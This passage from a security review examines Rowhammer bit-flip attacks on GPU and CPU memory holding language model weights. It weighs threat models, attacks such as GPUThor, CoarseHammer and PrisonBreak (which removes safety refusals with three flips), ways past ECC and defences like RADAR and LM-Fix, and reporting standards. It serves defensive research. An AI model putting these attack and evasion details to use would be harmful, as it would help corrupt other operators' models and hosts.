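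Double flips do harm because, on the A6000, an error that ECC detects but can't repair ends every program on the GPU and forces a reset. With ECC on, the researchers caused 94 such errors in four banks, about one per hour of hammering. If each reset took 18 minutes, as one study of cloud GPUs reported, the machine would be down nearly a quarter of the time. The card also replaces each damaged row with a spare, and each bank has only eight spares. After 18 hours, one bank ran out and the card reported itself defective. An attacker who wants to ruin a service and doesn't mind being noticed may therefore not need to change the weights.

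A triple flip is more dangerous because the model keeps running on corrupted data with no error reported. The researchers found one in the same tests on the A6000. But to change a particular weight this way, an attacker needs three weak cells within the 16 bytes around it, which hold eight BF16 weights or 16 INT8 weights. If the rest of the card resembled the four banks they tested, its 48 GB would contain about 100 such places. Finding them all, at one bank a day, would take over a year.

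Page tables are easier to attack under ECC than weights are. After detecting a double flip, the GPU lets running programs continue for about 10 milliseconds, during which they can use the corrupted data. Lin and colleagues took control of the host in that time. The triple flip and 26 of the 94 double flips were in suitable positions for this attack. The double flips worked against the host only with the IOMMU off, while the triple flip also worked with it on. Preparation took about four days and the final attack less than two minutes.

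The paper demonstrates a host takeover with ECC enabled only on the A6000, which the researchers owned. They rented the other three cards from a cloud company that did not let customers enable ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* overstated the result by reporting that the takeover works on all four cards with ECC enabled. The double flips on all four cards make it likely that ECC would fail on the other three too, and the researchers estimate that the A5000 would be forced to reset every 20 minutes.

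### HBM, GDDR7 and DDR5

No published attack has flipped bits on a GPU with HBM. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, and GPUThor found none on an A30, a smaller server card with HBM2. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA also saw none on the HBM2e cards it tested. But earlier researchers who tested HBM2 chips directly, with special equipment, flipped bits by opening a row about 20,000 times, only about 60% more than the A6000's weakest cell needed. The lack of flips on HBM cards may therefore be due to better countermeasures, or to attackers not yet knowing how to bypass them.

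Newer GPU memory chips also have built-in ECC. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, Hopper and Blackwell cards that support this feature turn it on automatically. It hides single flips by correcting them, so a test that finds no flips doesn't show whether none occurred or the chip corrected them. Several flips close together could still go uncorrected.

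Server GPUs from the A100 onwards can often confine a memory error to the program that triggered it, which makes forced resets less useful to an attacker. Lin and colleagues warn that triple flips would still allow a takeover on these GPUs, because the ECC is no stronger. Nobody has yet caused a triple flip on an A100.

The evidence on which GDDR cards are vulnerable is mixed. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers who attacked GDDR6 earlier in 2026 found most of the 25 GDDR6 cards they tested vulnerable, but could not compromise cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7. GPUThor caused no flips on the RTX 4090, L4, L40 or workstation cards from Ada, the generation after Ampere. But TechSpot describes GDDRHammer as working on both Ampere and Ada cards. The two teams may have tested cards with different memory chips, or one method may work better against Ada's countermeasures.

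The name of the GPU chip also doesn't show whether a card is vulnerable. GPUHammer and GPUThor found no flips on a laptop RTX 3080, and GPUThor found none on the A10, a server card with the same chip as the A6000. The RTX 3080 and the A10 both use GDDR6. GPUThor searched only 1 GB on each card where it found no flips, so these results show that the cards resisted this attack but don't rule out that a different one would work.

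Models that run on CPUs use DDR4 or DDR5 memory. Lin and colleagues cite attacks that flip bits in DDR5 despite the ECC inside its chips, and another that defeats the ECC of DDR4 servers. Those attacks did not target neural networks, and DeepHammer, ROBBIN and CoarseHammer, which did, all ran on older memory. Similar attacks on models would probably work on vulnerable DDR5, but the number of usable flips could be very different.

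### Advice to operators

NVIDIA's first notice, dated 9 July 2025, followed GPUHammer and recommended turning on ECC. This was sound advice at the time because ECC stopped the attack completely. On the A6000, however, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory, and it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in GPUHammer's tests.

NVIDIA issued a second notice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, the notice advises operators to combine ECC with the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares each GPU, and use data-centre cards where security matters most. The weakness is in the memory chips, so a driver update alone does not solve the problem.

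The IOMMU controls the GPU's access to the computer's main memory, so it doesn't protect weights already on the card. Both GPUBreach and the triple flip in GPUThor took over the host with the IOMMU on. To protect the model itself, it is more useful to keep untrusted programs off the card, or at least out of the memory banks that hold the weights.

Monitoring error counts should work well against a careless attacker. Single flips were hundreds of times more common than double flips in GPUThor's tests, so an attacker searching for a double flip with ECC on would usually cause many corrected errors. However, Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a triple flip looks like a single corrected error, so an operator who checks only for resets and replaced rows would miss it.

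There appear to be no publicly known Rowhammer attacks on GPUs outside a laboratory. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because forced resets look like faulty hardware and a corrupted weight leaves no record of how it changed. The GPUBreach code is already public, and The Next Web reports that the GPUThor researchers plan to release theirs on 15 November 2026. After that, an attacker with access to a vulnerable card will need much less expertise.

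Attacks on quantized language models in GPU memory also remain largely untested. GPUHammer damaged unquantized image classifiers, and GPUThor did not measure damage to models. GPUThor's flip rates suggest that CoarseHammer's approach could work on an Ampere workstation card with ECC off, where a model's normalization weights would contain thousands of target bits, but nobody seems to have tried it.

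## How to state a realistic threat model for a deployed language model

Papers on bit-flip attacks often move from a laboratory result to a warning in a few sentences. A handful of flips ruins a language model and Rowhammer can flip bits in real memory, so deployed models are at risk. Guo and colleagues introduce TFL, their attack that makes a model give chosen false answers, by noting that Rowhammer can cause bit flips and that a single flip can ruin models from several families. Both statements are true, but the warning follows only if six premises hold for the same attacker on the same machine:

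1. The attacker's program shares physical memory with the model.
2. Hammering can flip bits in that memory.
3. The attacker knows enough to choose a target.
4. The flips land on bits that do damage.
5. The corruption lasts, unnoticed, for as long as the attacker needs it.
6. The attacker has no easier way to get the same result.

If each of the six premises is 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all six hold is only 26%. The premises are not really independent, since a machine that lets strangers run programs tends to satisfy several at once, but an attack can still be unlikely when each premise is reasonable.

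### Shared memory that can flip

The assumption that an attacker shares memory with the model is realistic on clouds that rent out parts of a machine and on small devices that run many programs. It does not hold for an attacker who can only send prompts, or for outsiders when a server has a single user.

Sharing a machine with the victim is not always enough to carry out an attack. DeepHammer and some later attacks corrupted the operating system's cached copy of the model file, so the attacker needed access to that file, as Abumandour and colleagues point out. CoarseHammer doesn't require access to the file, but the attacker's program has to run on the same processor core as the victim while the model loads. If an operator loads the model once a month, an attacker who arrives the day after a load has to wait about four weeks for the next one, unless they can make the service restart.

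On a shared machine, an operator can also prevent other programs from flipping bits in the model's memory by keeping each program's data physically apart. Citadel, a system that does this, uses 7.2% more memory on average.

There is strong evidence that bits in DDR4 memory can be flipped, since all 40 measured modules had flippable bits. Xu and colleagues chose edge devices (small computers that run a model close to its users) as SilentStriker's targets because these usually lack error-correcting code (ECC) memory. ECC corrects nearly all isolated flips. Nobody has published a flip on a GPU with HBM. The DDR5 specification now includes a way to count how often each row is opened, so that the memory can act before neighbouring rows lose charge. Countermeasures that only make flippable bits rarer help more against attackers who need to flip specific bits than against CoarseHammer.

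### Enough knowledge, and flips that do damage

A white-box attacker is plausible when an operator runs a public model file unchanged. Private fine-tuning makes a precomputed list of bits out of date, but it protects much less against an attacker who accepts any bit in a high-precision tensor. Abumandour and colleagues fine-tuned six image and audio networks for 50 rounds while the CoarseHammer attack flipped up to four bits per round. Fine-tuning changed up to 40.1% of the 8-bit weights, but four of the networks still fell to chance accuracy in every run. In the other two, training repaired some of the damage between flips, so ResNet18 fell to chance in 92% of runs and ResNet50 in 44%. They did not repeat the experiment on language models.

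A bit flip changes a layer's output by the change in the weight times the activation it multiplies, so the same flip does more damage where the activation is large. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) traced single flips that ruin a model to a few activation channels, which are positions in a layer's input, with unusually large values. In OPT-125M, a small model, one such channel reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same change in a weight caused about 30 times as much error there. In Qwen2.5-7B, one channel peaked at 141, and flipping the top bit of one 8-bit weight on that channel raised the model's perplexity from 6.13 to 428,000.

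Single bits that ruin a quantized model when flipped are very rare. Liu and Chen randomly flipped three in every 10,000 bits of the 8-bit weights of Qwen2.5-7B, or nearly 16 million bits per trial. Perplexity passed 100 in only 34 of 1,000 trials. If single ruinous bits caused all those failures, the model has about 115 of them among 52 billion. Random flips in quantized weights are therefore almost useless to an attacker. An attack that relies on single ruinous bits becomes plausible when the attacker can flip exact bits, which typical DDR4 often allows, or can hit any bit of a high-precision tensor.

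### Corruption that nobody notices

How long the damage must last depends on the attacker's goal. Someone filing a fraudulent insurance claim needs one wrong answer, while someone who wants a service to give bad advice for a month needs every check in that month to miss the flip.

A drop to chance accuracy is easy to notice. DeepDyve, a defence that compares a network's answers with those of a smaller network, raised false alarms on 9% of inputs before a CoarseHammer attack. After 20 flips in each network, it flagged more than 96% of inputs. It could not correct the answers because it reran those inputs on the same corrupted network.

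*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) suggests regularly asking the model questions with known answers, but subtler damage is harder to catch this way. If an operator uses 20 four-option questions that the intact model always gets right, a model reduced to guessing would pass with a probability of about one in a trillion. If a flip makes 3.8% of answers wrong, as in the shared KV cache tests on MMLU-Pro, and the operator's questions use the corrupted block, the operator has a 54% chance of seeing an error. The real chance is probably lower, because nearly all the failures in the KV cache tests were on questions where the model was already unreliable, and this operator has left such questions out. If the attacker changed the answer to only one question, the operator will almost certainly miss it.

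### No easier attack

Most papers on bit flips in neural networks say little about why an attacker who can use Rowhammer to flip bits in memory would target the weights. Seaborn and Dullien of Google's Project Zero used Rowhammer to gain control of an operating system's kernel in 2015, four years before Rakin and colleagues published their search for bits that damage a network when flipped. Lin and colleagues note in the GPUBreach paper that earlier Rowhammer attacks on GPUs could only damage data such as model weights. GPUBreach went further by corrupting page tables, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that it also leaked secret keys from one of NVIDIA's cryptographic libraries.

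An attacker with that kind of access can write new weights directly. They don't have to search billions of bits for one that ruins the model, because changing a million weights is about as easy as changing one. They also don't need the target bit to sit in a weak memory cell that flips in the right direction. ECC does not stop them, because the memory calculates new check bits for every ordinary write and treats the new values as correct. The number format no longer matters. The attacker can also leave the model alone and edit its answers before they reach the user.

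An attacker can reach some goals more easily without hammering memory. One who wants to stop a service may be able to flood it with requests. According to Xu and colleagues, PrisonBreak, an attack on models' safety training, cut refusals in Llama-2-7B by 86% with three bit flips. But someone who only wants harmful text from an open model can download a copy and train the refusals out of it, so flipping bits makes sense only if the attacker wants somebody else's service to produce that text.

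An attacker may be able to corrupt data without being able to take over the machine. Abumandour and colleagues mention two defences, CATT and SoftTRR, that protect only kernel memory and page tables. Either one may block the usual routes to a takeover while leaving the weights exposed. A takeover also needs flips in suitable positions in a page table, whereas CoarseHammer can use almost any flip in its target tensors. A memory module with few weak cells might therefore allow CoarseHammer but not a takeover, although nobody seems to have compared the two on the same module.

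The other reply is that a small change is harder to notice. Taking over a host may involve exploiting a driver bug, starting a new process or crashing the machine on a failed attempt, and security software looks for these signs. A flipped bit changes no file on disk, and reloading the model can erase the evidence. SBFA's single flip keeps the weight within its layer's normal range, so a check for out-of-range values would miss it. However, an attacker who has taken over the host can make the same one-bit change and then leave. Hammering can also be detected, since it can cause crashes and, with ECC on, a run of corrected errors.

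These replies justify studying bit flips on machines that protect their page tables, and for attackers who care a great deal about staying hidden, but they don't show that such attackers are common. CoarseHammer's threat model assumes a machine that starts out uncompromised and runs current software, but this doesn't settle whether the same attacker could have taken it over.

### Three deployments

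The threat models below have the same six parts as before, plus the exposed tensors and the weakest premise. The cases are hypothetical, but each resembles equipment that researchers have tested.

| Part | 4-bit GGUF model on an edge computer | FP16 or INT8 model on a time-shared card | Single-tenant HBM server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Collapse to chance | Collapse to chance | Quietly wrong answers |
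| Knowledge | The public model file | Architecture only | Architecture at most |
| Access to the machine | Unprivileged program, running while the model loads | The attacker's own GPU programs, taking turns with the victim's | Prompts only, or a hostile software package |
| Power to flip bits | Rowhammer on DDR4; any bit in a target tensor | Rowhammer on GDDR6; weak cells in fixed positions | None shown on GPUs with HBM |
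| Deployment | Llama-3.2-3B in Q4_K_M, run on the CPU; weights fixed | Language model on an RTX A6000; weights fixed | FP8 language model on an H100; regular updates |
| Defences | Targeted Row Refresh; no ECC | Countermeasure in the memory chips; ECC off | ECC on; no other customers |
| Exposed tensors and formats | FP32 normalization weights, scales stored with the 4-bit codes, 16-bit KV cache | FP16 version: all weights. INT8 version: wider scales and normalization weights. Both: 16-bit KV cache | BF16 normalization weights, scales, KV cache, if anyone can flip them |
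| Weakest premise | Shared memory | No easier attack | Flippable memory; for outsiders, shared memory |

The edge computer scenario has the best experimental support. CoarseHammer ruined this model in this format in simulation, and it ruined the same Llama model on a real DDR4 desktop. That desktop loaded its models through PyTorch, whereas llama.cpp normally maps the model file into memory instead of copying it, so the attacker would have to place the data differently. A flip in the cached file could also survive a restart of the program, because the operating system may reuse the damaged page.

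The hardest step is getting a hostile program onto the device, because many edge computers run only their operator's software. If this one accepts third-party apps, the last premise becomes the doubtful one, since an app may be able to exploit an ordinary software flaw to take full control of a small, rarely updated computer. The lack of ECC also needs checking, because TechSpot reports that NVIDIA's advice to turn on ECC covers Jetson, its line of small computers for edge devices.

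On the time-shared card, FP16 weights are a much better target than INT8 weights for an attacker who can only corrupt data, because one exponent flip of the kind GPUHammer caused can be enough. With INT8, the attacker would have to hit the KV cache or the few tensors stored in wider formats. But if the attacker can corrupt page tables, as in GPUBreach, the format makes no difference, so switching to INT8 doesn't protect the model.

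Turning on ECC helps more. According to OSG, it stops GPUBreach, though not GPUThor. Giving the customer a whole card is safer still.

On the HBM server, a hostile software package may not need a bit flip, because a package loaded by the serving program can usually write to the model's memory with that program's permissions. Untrusted packages are therefore a constant concern, while Rowhammer is a concern here mainly when the weights pass through the server's DDR5 memory on their way to the GPU.

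### Defences and the attackers they assume

A defence is only as good as the attacker its designers tested it against. Rotated Robustness is a useful example because Liu and Chen state its limits clearly. It spreads each unusually large activation over many channels, so that no single weight multiplies all of it. If X holds a layer's inputs, W its weights and Q is a rotation matrix, then:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

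The computer stores the rotated weights, QᵀW, and rotates the inputs as they arrive, which leaves the output unchanged apart from rounding. If one channel among 4,096 carries a value of 100, a rotation that mixes all channels equally spreads it into 4,096 contributions of about 1.6 each (100/√4,096). The error from a bit flip in one stored weight is then multiplied by about 1.6 instead of 100.

Liu and Chen define three attackers. The black-box attacker knows nothing and causes random flips. The grey-box attacker has the stored weights and gradients but doesn't know how the defence is set up, while the white-box attacker knows that too. Many papers would call their grey-box attacker white-box, so readers can't tell much from the label alone about what an attacker knows. All three can change only the INT8 codes of linear layers, which perform matrix multiplications and hold most of a model's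 weights.

Under the grey-box search, undefended models exceeded a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With the defence, the five largest of the eight models stayed below that perplexity through all 100 flips. The white-box attacker had to change between 1,906 and 12,197 bits to recreate a fault that had needed one flip in each of three undefended models. Liu and Chen say this is not a lower bound on the number of flips other attacks would need. QuaRot, a rotation method for improving quantization, also kept the five largest models below a perplexity of 100, so operators who already use it may have much of this protection.

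In the tests, the attackers could not change the FP32 scales or the normalization weights that CoarseHammer targets, and the rotation protects neither. The defence also adds critical data, about 12 KiB for a layer with 2,048 inputs, which the attackers could not change either. Part of this data is a list of signs, each stored as an 8-bit 1 or −1. If the program multiplies by the stored number, flipping the top bit of a 1 gives −127, and one of the layer's inputs becomes 127 times too large.

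Older defences have similar gaps. RADAR keeps short signatures for groups of 8-bit weights and concentrates on their top bits, because search-based attacks nearly always choose those. HASHTAG checks only the layers that a gradient search would attack. Abumandour and colleagues point out that another defence adds error correction to the 8-bit weights but leaves the 32-bit biases unprotected. A checksum that covers only the weight codes will also miss a changed scale. Storing weights as single bits raised the average number of flips that Rakin and colleagues' search needed on ResNet-20 from 28 to 541, but it left the wide tensors unchanged.

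RADAR also did badly when Liu and Chen moved it to language models. Two flips chosen to cancel out in a signature got past it. It also failed every time in the random test, because RADAR suppresses a whole group of weights when it detects an error, and the 512-weight groups averaged 1.2 flips each. No Rowhammer attacker could cause that many flips, so this failure matters less than the two-flip bypass.

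### Finding the damage afterwards

LM-Fix checks for damage instead of trying to prevent it. After the model generates each reply, the server runs a fixed test prompt through it and compares the last layer's output with a stored copy. Any difference raises an alarm before the user sees the reply. Because the test runs through the whole model, it can detect many flips in scales and normalization weights that a checksum of weight codes would miss.

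Tahmasivand and colleagues tested LM-Fix by injecting 500,000 random single flips into each of ten models. Their abstract gives a detection rate of over 94%, but with a 200-token test prompt, the rate was lower for five of the ten models. Most missed flips were in low-order bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. LM-Fix also caught every flip set they tried from PrisonBreak and from *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025), a paper by some of the same researchers. None of these attacks was designed to evade detection by the test prompt.

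Karamat and colleagues object that an attacker could exploit a test that uses a fixed prompt. For example, the test would not detect a flip in the embedding of a word that isn't in the prompt, or in another request's KV cache. An attacker can also search for weak cells in advance, and Al Nahian and colleagues estimate that a flip then takes only milliseconds. This weakens Tahmasivand and colleagues' argument that less frequent checks would also be safe, which relies on GPUHammer having needed about 30 hours per memory bank to cause an effective flip.

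BitFlipScope, by Karamat and colleagues, finds the damaged part of a model that an operator already suspects is corrupted. Without a clean copy, it strengthens and weakens each block of layers in turn and measures how much the model's errors change. Adjusting the damaged block changes the errors far more than adjusting the others, and BitFlipScope then switches that block off. With a clean copy, it finds the damaged weights and restores them. The tests used flips that GenBFA's method picked in attention and feed-forward weights, so they don't show whether BitFlipScope can find a damaged normalization weight or scale.

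| Defence | What the tests corrupted | Reported result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated Robustness | INT8 codes of linear layers | Three smallest models: perplexity passed 100 after 79 and 99 flips in two, and not within 100 in the third | Prompt processing 5.2–14.1% slower, each new token 0.5–9.8% slower, under 0.6% more storage |
| RADAR, retested by Liu and Chen | INT8 codes of linear layers | All eight models passed a perplexity of 100 within 100 chosen flips | Prompt processing 2.2–4.9% slower, new tokens up to 131% slower |
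| LM-Fix | Random parameter bits; two published attacks | Detected 91.1–99.8% of single flips with a 200-token test | Replies 1.0–7.7% slower; 1.9–5% more memory for repairs |
| BitFlipScope, no clean copy | One chosen flip at a time in attention or feed-forward weights | Llama-3.2-3B: accuracy back from 3.2% to 51%, against 61% intact | At least 64 passes through the model for a 32-block model |

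The recovered Llama model is still ten points worse than the intact one, so an operator with a clean copy should reload that copy. Reloading a very large model can be slow, as Karamat and colleagues argue, but the 4-bit model on the edge computer is only about 2 GB. LM-Fix avoids a reload by rebuilding up to 50 damaged values per layer from stored data. Neither repair removes the weak memory cell, so the attacker can flip the bit again if the same data stays there.

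### What a paper should report

In its advice on the GPUHammer attack by Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA said that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings". A flip count leaves all of that out. To let others judge whether an attack is realistic, a paper should give:

1. The attacker's goal, the score that counts as success, and how long the damage has to last.
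2. Exactly what the attacker has: the victim's weights, a related public model, or only the architecture. The quantization settings belong here too.
3. What the attacker can run on the machine, whether they can read the model file, and whether they must be present when the model loads.
4. The memory type, how many modules or cards the researchers tested, the rate of flippable bits, and the size of the pages in which the system allocates memory.
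5. The format of every kind of stored tensor, including scales, biases, normalization weights and the KV cache, and which of them the attacker could change.
6. Whether the flips were simulated or physical. For physical attacks, the number planned, the number that landed and the number of unwanted flips.
7. The share of runs that failed, alongside the median number of flips in those that succeeded.
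8. The results of the same number of random flips, both across the whole model and within the high-precision tensors.
9. Which defences were on, with their settings, and whether the attacker knew about them and adapted. A paper on a defence should also say whether the attacker could corrupt the defence's own data.
10. What the operator would see during and after the attack, such as crashes, corrected memory errors or odd answers, and what it would take to repair the model.
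11. Whether the same attacker could corrupt page tables or take over the host, and if not, what stops them.
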